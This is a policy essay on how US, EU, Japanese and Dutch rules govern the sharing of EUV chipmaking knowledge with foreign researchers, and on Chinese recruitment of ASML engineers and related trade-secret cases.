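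The law would limit the president most in dealings with Beijing. BIS was able to suspend the Affiliates Rule as part of the November 2025 truce because it had written the rule itself, but it could not so easily suspend controls that Congress had ordered. Chinese negotiators would have less reason to offer concessions on rare earths in return for looser controls on chipmaking machines, and allied governments could no longer hope that Washington would trade the controls away.

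## Where open research ends and controlled technology begins

Export controls cover technical knowledge as well as machines, so a professor can export technology by emailing a design file to Shanghai or, under American law, by showing it to a Chinese visitor in Texas. Governments exempt most university research because science depends on shared results, but the United States, the European Union and Japan set different limits on the exemption.

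Even without an exemption, engineers can share much of what they know without a licence. The American and EU lists restrict the technology "required" for a listed machine, meaning the knowledge responsible for the features that put the machine on the list. An EUV machine is listed because of the short wavelength of its light. Textbooks explain why hot tin emits such light, and anyone may teach that explanation. A toolmaker's unpublished method of hitting tin droplets with a laser to produce the light is much more likely to need a licence.

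### Teaching as an export

When someone in the United States releases controlled technical knowledge to a foreign national, American law calls this a deemed export. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the American regulations, counts conversations and documents as releases. Looking at a machine also counts if doing so reveals controlled technology. The deemed export rule also covers source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not object code, the form a computer runs.

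The deemed export rule is based on a person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains that the rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States or to people with protected status, such as refugees.

A deemed export needs a licence only if BIS would require one to send the same knowledge to the recipient's country. Even then it may not need one, because BIS has exempted deemed exports from some of the licence requirements it has introduced for chipmaking technology since 2022. A university must therefore find the right list entry and read its terms, and it can ask BIS for a ruling if it is unsure.

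### The directive of 1985

The American exemption for research goes back to a Cold War dispute about Soviet spying. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that the Soviet Union had acquired much American technology but that little of it had come through universities. The panel expected the problem to grow as universities, government and industry worked together more closely.

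In directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), President Reagan told agencies to leave the results of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. An agency that saw a danger in releasing the results was to classify the work, preferably before awarding the grant. Universities would then know from the start whether a project was open or classified.

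Academics welcomed the directive, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that it contained a loophole. The directive's last sentence forbids other restrictions on unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and export control law is such a statute. Researchers therefore rely mainly on the exclusion that BIS has written into its own regulations.

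BIS defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and which the researchers have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or security reasons. American export controls do not cover technology that arises from such research if the researchers intend to publish it. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirms that this holds even if no journal accepts the paper. An author can also send a manuscript to foreign co-authors and reviewers before publication.

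The exclusion is wider than the directive, which distinguished fundamental research from industrial development and design and covered only federally funded work. The BIS definition has neither limit, so a group working on a brighter EUV light source can qualify even when a toolmaker funds it, provided it is free to publish what it finds.

### What loses the exclusion

The contract with the sponsor often decides the matter. Under the BIS rules, the results stop being free in these cases:

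- The researchers accept a sponsor's right to block publication. The results become free again if the restriction ends.
- The university or company decides to keep a result confidential, for example to sell it. Controls can apply from the moment of that decision.
- A government sponsor imposes specific security conditions, such as a ban on foreign participants. The results stay controlled until the researchers have met the conditions and may publish freely.

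A sponsor may still read a draft to make sure it does not reveal the sponsor's confidential information, and may briefly delay publication to protect a patent. A general reminder in the contract that export laws exist also does no harm.

Berkeley Lab, an American national laboratory, tells its staff that they also lose the fundamental research exclusion if they accept limits on the citizenship of team members. A sponsor that bars Chinese researchers as a precaution can therefore bring a whole project under export controls.

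The exclusion covers the results of research but not controlled information supplied for it, which may include a company's confidential data. The University of Akron's *Fundamental Research* says its researchers must protect such information even when their results are free of controls. The exclusion also does not cover equipment or materials, so a group may publish everything it has learned from a prototype and still need a licence to ship the prototype.

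### The European test of purpose

The EU's dual-use regulation also exempts information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", but it defines such research by its aim. The work must seek new knowledge of fundamental principles and must not be "primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". A study of how tin plasma emits light would normally qualify. A project to raise the output of an EUV source from 300 to 600 watts probably would not, even if the group planned to publish every result.

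This test is harder to apply than the American one because it depends on a scientist's aim, which is harder for a lawyer to establish than the terms of a contract. Most work on chipmaking has both scientific and practical aims, and researchers have an incentive to stress the practical ones when they apply for grants.

In 2012 the Dutch government applied the European rule to a paper on bird flu, requiring the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending it to an American journal. A Dutch court upheld the demand in 2013, reasoning that the work had a practical goal and so went beyond basic research. An appeal court set the judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, which left open whether such a paper needs a licence. Because the case concerned a dangerous virus and the government granted the licence, it is weak evidence of how officials would treat a paper on tin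 plasma.

European law is much more lenient than American law about sharing controlled technology with foreigners inside its borders. EU controls apply to sending the technology out of the EU, including by email or telephone, and to giving someone outside the EU access to it online. The EU has no general deemed export rule, so a Dutch professor can usually show a file to a Chinese colleague in Eindhoven without a licence. The EU regulation covers some technical help to visitors, but only for weapons and certain military uses.

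### Japan's test of foreign influence

Japan has long controlled the transfer of sensitive technology from residents to non-residents inside the country. METI's *大学・研究機関における安全保障貿易管理に関する事例集* (2023), a casebook for universities, explains that this is because a non-resident will probably leave Japan eventually and take the knowledge along. But foreigners become residents once they take a job in Japan or have stayed for six months, so most doctoral students soon fell outside the rule.

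Since 1 May 2022, METI has also required a licence when the recipient is a resident under strong foreign influence. METI's *Request for Your Cooperation for Compliance with the Regulations of Deemed Export* (2021) describes three categories:

- people under the control of a foreign government, company or university by contract, such as a professor who also has a post abroad;
- people who depend financially on a foreign government, such as a student with a scholarship from one;
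- people who act in Japan on a foreign government's instructions.

The rule also applies to Japanese citizens (University of Tsukuba, 2022). METI asks everyone who may handle controlled technology to declare such ties, and stresses that a person in one of the categories is not necessarily a security concern. A foreign grant paid to the university rather than the researcher does not count as such a tie.

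Japan also exempts basic scientific research and defines it in a way close to the European definition. Kono, Sato and Chu responded to the wider rule in *Economic Security and Universities* (2023), which examines the importance of a safeguard clause for academia. The categories remain in force, and METI kept them when it updated its guidance for universities in November 2025.

### A Chinese student and a toolmaker's files

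Suppose a university group studies the tin plasma in EUV light sources. A toolmaker funds part of the work and supplies confidential design files. One of the group's doctoral students is a Chinese citizen without permanent residence in any other country. Suppose also that BIS requires a licence to release the files to a Chinese citizen, and that the files fall under the EU's controls on EUV technology.

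| Step | University in the United States | University in the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| The student takes a listed course on plasma physics and reads published papers | Free | Free |
| The student helps to measure the plasma in a project whose results the group may publish | Free | Free |
| The student runs the toolmaker's simulation program without seeing its source code | Free, unless the program reveals controlled technology | Free |
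| The student opens the design files in the laboratory | Licence | No Dutch licence; perhaps an American one |
| The student opens the design files during a visit to Beijing | Licence | Licence |
| The group emails its unpublished measurements to a partner in Beijing | Free if the group intends to publish them | Free if the work is basic research; otherwise a licence for any controlled results |
| The group sends a journal a paper that contains none of the toolmaker's data | Free | Free if the work is basic research; otherwise uncertain |

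The rules differ most for the design files. The American university must either get a licence before the student sees them or store them where the student cannot open them. With the second option, the student can still do the measurements. The Dutch university can let the student read the files as long as the student and the files stay in the EU, though the toolmaker's contract may forbid it.

American law can also apply in the Dutch laboratory. A file from an American supplier such as Cymer remains under American law in Eindhoven, and showing it to the student is a deemed re-export to China. If the Dutch toolmaker has mixed American technology with its own, the ordinary 25 per cent threshold applies, but the toolmaker must file a report with BIS before relying on it. The laboratory may therefore need an American licence to show the student some files but not others.

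If the contract gives the toolmaker 60 days to read each draft, the results stay free of US export controls as long as the toolmaker may only remove its own data or apply for a patent. If it can veto the paper, the exclusion no longer covers the results, and the university may need a licence before sharing them with its own student. In the Netherlands, the veto would make no difference while the work stayed in the EU.

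In Japan, whether the student needed a licence would depend on who paid them. A student who had lived there for a year on a Japanese university's salary could normally read the files without one. If the student were on a Chinese government scholarship, the university would have to apply to METI first.

### The Dutch plan to screen researchers

Dutch law does not treat a technical conversation within the Netherlands as an export, so the government has tried to control who may enter laboratories. It already supervises access to certain knowledge under sanctions on North Korea, Iran, Belarus and Russia, but this supervision does not cover students from China. Universities make their own checks and say they turn away hundreds of researchers and doctoral candidates a year.

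In 2022 the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, announced that the state would screen researchers and master's students in sensitive fields. The draft law followed in April 2025 and applied to people of every nationality. According to the IT news site Computable, the sensitive fields included microchips, AI and quantum technology. The student in the example would have needed to pass a screening before starting work.

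The universities' joint response, *Zware lasten, schijn van veiligheid* ("Heavy burdens, a semblance of security", 2025), objected that the bill listed broad technologies without a method for deciding which research was risky, but it did not reject screening in principle. One possible method uses technology readiness levels, a scale from basic idea to finished product, but many fields of research have no agreed level.

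The universities expected this vagueness to make them overly cautious. Groups doing sensitive work often share laboratories and measuring equipment with groups doing ordinary work, and separating them could mean rebuilding much of a campus, so universities would have to screen entire laboratories or faculties. The ministry had assumed 8,000 screenings a year, while the universities thought they alone might need several times that number. They also warned that a rejected researcher could get the same knowledge through a partner university elsewhere in Europe.

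The ministry estimated that the 37 institutions would have spent €32 million at the start and €8.1 million a year after that, or about €1,000 per screening. The universities have an interest in lighter rules, and their forecast of the numbers is as uncertain as the ministry's because there is no method for picking out risky research. But the government's advisers on regulatory burden also found too little evidence that the bill was workable, and NWO-I, which runs national research institutes, called it disproportionate.

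The current Dutch education minister, Rianne Letschert, accepted much of this criticism in June 2026. In *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), a letter to parliament, she wrote that broad screening was not feasible, but that doing nothing was not an option either. She also wrote that few people understand the latest research, the security risks and the geopolitics well enough to say which projects are sensitive, and that they work for many different organisations. The government could not yet bring them together.

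The bill also left universities to designate their own sensitive departments. Lawyers concluded that universities would have to publish those decisions, which would show foreign spies where to look. Letschert now wants the state to designate these departments instead. The governing parties had agreed to screen only people from outside the EU, but the government considers that legally untenable, so any screening will have to include Dutch researchers too.

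Letschert is now studying a narrower scheme, as the Dutch government's *Stand van zaken haalbaarheidsanalyse screening kennisveiligheid* (2026) confirmed in October. It would cover fewer technologies and might exclude students, according to Vox magazine's *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (2026). The universities had similarly suggested in 2025 starting with only researchers in a few clearly defined fields. The royal academy of sciences, KNAW, and the research funder NWO welcomed the change but still see risks of discrimination and harm to academic freedom. Letschert is also considering requiring institutions to control access themselves. She hopes to report on the plan's feasibility in spring 2027.

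Universities lack the expertise to do all the screening, according to a study by the research institute RAND Europe for the education ministry, reported in Cursor's *fraud complicates screening at universities* (2026). Applicants can leave military projects off their CVs or forge diplomas, and universities will struggle to detect this if a foreign government helps. The universities had already acknowledged in 2025 that they have neither the powers nor the intelligence information for such checks. RAND Europe recommends that universities and governments share more information, screen people more than once and work with other European countries.

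Japanese academics have a more practical complaint. METI's *研究者を守る安全保障貿易管理* (2026), a guide published in April, describes researchers who assume that export control is the compliance office's job and do not know how far they should be involved. The guide explains what they must do themselves when they travel, start a joint project or take on a foreign student. METI has also added examples of fields that need special care to its main guidance, according to *安全保障貿易に係る機微技術管理ガイダンス（大学・研究機関用）第五版 改訂ポイント* (2025). These examples help researchers notice a problem, but someone who understands the work still has to decide whether a particular result needs a licence.

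## Joint research centres and the movement of engineers

Scientists in Japan, the United States and Europe worked out the principles of EUV lithography largely in the open, decades before governments restricted the machines. ASML and its suppliers then spent years solving engineering problems and kept the solutions secret. Engineers who change jobs can take both kinds of knowledge with them, but rules can protect only the company secrets, because published research cannot be withdrawn.

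### How EUV left the laboratory

ASML's own history, *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), traces EUV lithography to Russian research on multilayer mirrors in the 1970s. Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, built on this work to project the first EUV images in the mid-1980s. When he presented the results at a conference in 1986, the audience was highly sceptical.

Andrew Hawryluk had a similar experience at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Over Christmas 1987 he wrote a 30-page paper on EUV lithography, which was received so badly at a conference that he resolved never to speak on the subject again. A week later William Brinkman of Bell Labs called him. Brinkman later persuaded the US Department of Energy to fund EUV research at Livermore and at Sandia, another weapons laboratory. Sandia National Laboratories' *Extreme Ultra Violet Lithography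 (EUVL) Milestone Celebration Background* says that the researchers had seen a use for their defence work in chipmaking.

Public money would not pay for a production machine. In 1997 American chipmakers, including Intel, set up EUV LLC and hired Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley to develop extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography further. *EUV LLC* (Gwyn and Wurm, 2008) describes a three-year programme that grew to six years. The laboratories built the Engineering Test Stand, which insideHPC's *LLNL to Lead Research on Advancing Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2025) calls the first prototype EUV exposure tool.

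ASML started its own programme the same year. In 1998 it formed a European consortium with Zeiss and the light-source supplier Oxford Instruments, and a year later the consortium began working with EUV LLC. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006 to two research centres, imec in Belgium and a state university college in Albany, New York. Researchers there studied how to fit an EUV machine into chip production, and in 2008 the Albany team made the first full-field test chips.

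The machine was still far too slow for a fab. Jos Benschop, who had led the programme from the start, had once expected volume production in 2006. In 2012, Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to help pay for five years of research in return for stakes in ASML. ASML bought the light-source maker Cymer in 2013, but Cymer's source missed its power targets for years. Once it reached 250 watts, a machine could expose 125 wafers an hour. In 2019, Samsung sold the first phones with chips made by EUV.

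Anyone can read about the principles of EUV, but the fixes that turned ASML's prototype into a usable machine are mostly known only inside the company. Keeping the research secret in the 1980s would probably have done more harm than good, because few experts then believed in EUV and the first people to take it further worked at other institutions, some of them abroad.

### How imec chooses its partners

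Imec, which the government of Flanders founded in 1984, lets competing companies develop chip technology together before they turn it into products. According to imec, the model began with an agreement under which Philips sent a hundred employees to work in the centre's cleanroom. Intel, Samsung and TSMC later joined on similar terms. In 2024 CEPA reported that industry provided 75 per cent of imec's funding and that people of more than 100 nationalities worked at its headquarters in Leuven.

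Visiting engineers can learn a great deal at joint research centres. *imec opens NanoIC pilot line to drive innovation in sub-2 nm SoC* describes a new production line for experimental chips, due to receive ASML's latest EUV machine in March 2026. Chipmakers, toolmakers, start-ups and universities all work on the line, so their staff may see how several companies' newest equipment performs together years before it reaches a fab.

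Chinese companies used to take part in joint research. The Japan Times (2021) reported that imec had joined Huawei and the American chip designer Qualcomm in helping SMIC set up a research company, and China's premier visited Leuven in October 2018. Within eight months of the visit, the United States had put Huawei on the Entity List. In 2021 imec was still taking part in a scholarship programme for Chinese postdoctoral researchers, and told BNN Bloomberg that it strictly followed export rules, including US rules.

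Imec has since gone further than those rules. According to van Gerven's *Imec is backing off from China*, the Flemish economy minister said imec should concentrate on "like-minded countries", and the ministry later reported a drastic reduction in imec's work with Chinese partners. By July 2024 only projects that imec considered "non-critical" remained. Its chief executive at the time, Luc Van den hove, told CEPA it was winding those down "at a very high speed". A later CEPA article says imec has broken its ties with China under pressure from Brussels and Washington.

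Governments and partners had much of their influence over imec because they funded it. Imec secured €2.5 billion under the EU's Chips Act, a subsidy programme for the industry, and van Gerven expected such funding to come with conditions. Many of the companies that provide the rest of imec's funding had already retreated from China under American pressure. Belgium, like other EU countries, has no equivalent of the US Entity List, but a research centre can still turn away a partner without one.

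These decisions concern organisations and projects. In its published statements on China, imec does not bar people solely for being Chinese citizens. The Belgian state decides who may live in the country, and has deported Chinese researchers at imec whom it suspected of spying.

Cooperation among allies has become closer. Imec and Zeiss have extended a partnership until 2029, according to I-Connect007's *Imec, ZEISS Intensify Collaboration with the Signing of a New Strategic Partnership*. Eindhoven University of Technology has formed an alliance with imec, and the university's rector told Bits&Chips that European institutions should share people, knowledge and infrastructure. CSIS's *Imec* recommends that the United States work more with imec, partly to avoid paying for the same facilities twice.

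### Who publishes chip research

Publication counts suggest that China no longer depends on Western laboratories for its science, and that excluding its researchers from them would therefore hurt it less than it once would have. The counts vary widely with the method. The National Science Board's *Semiconductor Research Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2025) uses Scopus, a commercial database of journals and conference papers. *Key trends in global semiconductor research*, from ETO, a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, covers chip design and fabrication and leaves out papers without an English title or abstract. ETO has since published newer figures.

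| Source | Papers from | China | United States | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Board | 2023 | 42% | 6% | Divides each paper among its authors' countries |
| ETO, earlier figures | 2018–2023 | 34% | 15% | Counts a paper for every country with an author |
| ETO, newer figures | 2019–2024 | 22% | 13% | The same, for English-language papers |

ETO's two rows cover almost the same years, but China's share differs by 12 percentage points between them. The newer figures imply a total of about 94,000 papers, compared with 475,000 before, so ETO must have defined the field much more narrowly. The difference between the rows is therefore not evidence of a trend, although China ranks first in every count.

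China also does well on citations. In ETO's earlier data, half of the most-cited tenth of papers had an author at a Chinese institution, compared with 22 per cent for the United States and 17 per cent for Europe. Several of the ten most-cited papers deal with graphene and other very thin materials, and are of little use for building machines for today's fabs. ETO also warns that its data exclude research inside companies, where much chip research takes place. China ranks near the top of these tables but near the bottom of the lithography market, which suggests that the knowledge it lacks is mostly unpublished.

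Chinese and American researchers wrote 25,530 joint papers between 2002 and 2023, more than researchers from any other pair of countries. NCSES's *International Collaboration in Semiconductor Research* (2026), from the statistics office of the US National Science Foundation, puts the total up to 2024 at nearly 27,000. The difference suggests some 1,300 to 1,500 joint papers in 2024, above the 2002–2023 average of about 1,160 a year. That average includes the early 2000s, when China published much less, and the later count may include older papers missing from the first, so it is unclear from these figures whether the export controls reduced cooperation.

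Researchers in the United States and Germany wrote about 10,000 papers together over the same period, the third-highest total. China must therefore have had no more joint papers than that with any single European country.

A break in cooperation would affect a larger share of American research than of Chinese research. In 2024, 53 per cent of American semiconductor papers had a foreign co-author, compared with 17 per cent of Chinese ones. American output fell by 31 per cent between 2018 and 2023.

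All these counts assign authors to countries by the address of their institution. A Chinese doctoral student in Eindhoven counts as Dutch, and an engineer who leaves ASML for Shanghai counts as Chinese from their next paper.

### Recruits from ASML

Former ASML employees contributed much to China's EUV prototype. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a recruitment drive that began in 2019 and promised experts abroad a signing bonus of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000) and help buying a home. The drive especially targeted recently retired engineers born in China. One recruit received an identity card in a false name and found former ASML colleagues in the laboratory also using aliases.

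Huawei's recruiters have approached ASML staff in the Netherlands since at least 2020, two employees told Reuters. In March 2025 an optics institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries and research grants of up to 4 million yuan for lithography researchers with doctorates. The best-known recruit is Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, whose team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. According to Asia Times (2025), Lin leads one of two Chinese teams developing such sources.

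Reuters based its account of life inside the laboratory on a few unnamed people, but took the details of the bonuses and patents from documents. Its sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the veterans. Textbooks already explain tin plasma, but an engineer who remembers which designs ASML tried and abandoned can save a new team years of work, even without taking any files.

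Engineers' experience is hard to protect. ASML binds its staff to confidentiality, but told Reuters that it could not control where they worked after leaving. European privacy law limits how closely it can track them. Dutch law has no equivalent of the American limits on what citizens may do for advanced Chinese fabs, and such a rule would not bind a Chinese citizen who went home.

The project drew on equipment as well as people. It bought parts from older ASML machines through intermediaries, and about 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk. Auctions in China were still selling older ASML lithography equipment in October 2025. Screening researchers would not slow this down, though tighter resale rules might.

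Any estimate of how much time the veterans will save depends partly on how long ASML took. Reuters and Heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* date ASML's first prototype to 2001, 18 years before EUV chips went on sale. According to Hofman, ASML only set up the team in 2001 and finished the prototype in 2006, which shortens the gap to 13 years. China's target dates of 2028 and 2030 would come three to five years after its own prototype.

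### Files that ended up in court

The court cases concern documents and software, which are easier to trace than experience. XTAL, a Californian company, obtained secrets from Brion, an ASML subsidiary that writes software to correct circuit patterns before printing. According to eeNews Europe, six former employees took the information with them. ASML (2019) announced that a court had awarded it $845 million that year, based mainly on the research costs XTAL had saved through the theft.

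XTAL was bankrupt and could not pay, although ASML expected to receive most of its intellectual property. The court also ordered XTAL to stop developing the disputed software. But ASML's lawyer had told the court that a former ASML engineer founded XTAL and a Beijing company, Dongfang Jingyuan, a month apart, and that the two companies worked together. ASML later accused Dongfang Jingyuan of potentially stealing its secrets too, according to an article republished by CSET. IO+'s *XTAL's IP is ASML's compensation for uncollectable $845 million fine* reports that ASML rejected suggestions that the Chinese government had coordinated the theft. Reuters, citing court documents, says the engineer now operates in Beijing with government support.

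In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a 43-year-old Russian to three years in prison for using Google Drive and Telegram to share files from ASML and another technology company with someone in Russia. The court acquitted him of taking payment, according to Newsday, and of carrying similar files to Russia on USB sticks. The judges said it did not matter that the files might be outdated, because they could still be valuable to a less advanced country, according to a translation in Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025).

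The same reasoning would apply to old ASML files sent to China, but prosecutors would need a different law, because the sanctions under which the Russian was convicted do not cover China. A lawyer told WorldECR (2025) that prosecutors could have used export control law instead, which would also cover transfers to China if the files contained listed technology.

In Taiwan's best-known case, which did not involve China, Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron and asked former colleagues for confidential data on etching in TSMC's 2-nanometre process. They let him have photographs, which Tokyo Electron could use to improve its machines and win more orders from TSMC, according to prosecutors cited in Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* reports that the court found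 Chen had acted to do better at his job.

Chen's ten-year sentence became final in July 2026. The court suspended the penalty against Tokyo Electron's unit on condition that it paid NT$100 million (about $3 million) to TSMC and NT$50 million to the state, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the 2-nanometre data had reached third parties. Toolmakers and chipmakers have to exchange some data to develop machines, so the offence lay in obtaining it without TSMC's permission, which a check for links to China would not have detected.

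Another case is closer to the usual fear that engineers will take technology to China. *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (Hsieh and Kao, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse a former deputy manager of copying 21 documents and planning a company in China that would recruit Taiwanese engineers. TSMC recovered the copies before anyone passed them on. It had noticed irregularities in both Taiwanese cases through internal investigations.

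### Whom screening would stop

Supporters of tighter screening are concerned about universities as well as companies. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in 2024 that hundreds of millions of dollars in American research funding had helped China advance technologically and militarily over a decade. It published further reports in September 2025, including one on six universities, among them Stanford and Purdue. Dutch intelligence officials warned in April 2025 that China was recruiting Western scientists and employees of high-tech companies. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) cites a China specialist who called the loss of ASML's knowledge a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities.

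The Dutch defence ministry told Reuters that screening should also cover people "at risk of being pressured". This is a serious argument, because a researcher with no wish to pass on secrets could be pressured through relatives in China. But the ministry was describing checks at research institutions, while the ASML veterans and all the defendants in the court cases got their knowledge from companies. Checking a doctoral student also does little to predict what the same person will do on retiring from ASML 30 years later.

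Screening also rejects many harmless people when offenders are rare. The Dutch government once planned to screen 8,000 people a year. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of them would leak secrets, and that the check catches half of those 10 but wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the others. It would stop 5 leakers and turn away about 160 innocent applicants. Screening a smaller group with access to real secrets would stop more leakers for each innocent applicant rejected, which favours the narrower scheme that the Dutch government is now studying.

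Imec's security managers make a related argument for tailoring controls to each project. In a talk summarised in SEMI's *A Human-Centered Approach to R&D Security* (2026), they argued that rigid controls slow experiments and drive researchers to unapproved software, which creates new weaknesses. Imec has a commercial interest in attracting researchers, but it would also suffer if its partners' secrets leaked.

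Companies that exclude people by nationality also lose the work those people would have done. ASML benefited from Lin Nan's work before China did. A company can limit the risk of losing secrets without refusing to hire. ASML already lets only selected employees see its EUV secrets, and it could pay the most important of them to stay out of the field for some years after they leave. Those payments would have to compete with signing bonuses of at least $420,000, and a Dutch court could do little if an engineer accepted the payments but moved to Shenzhen to work in the field.
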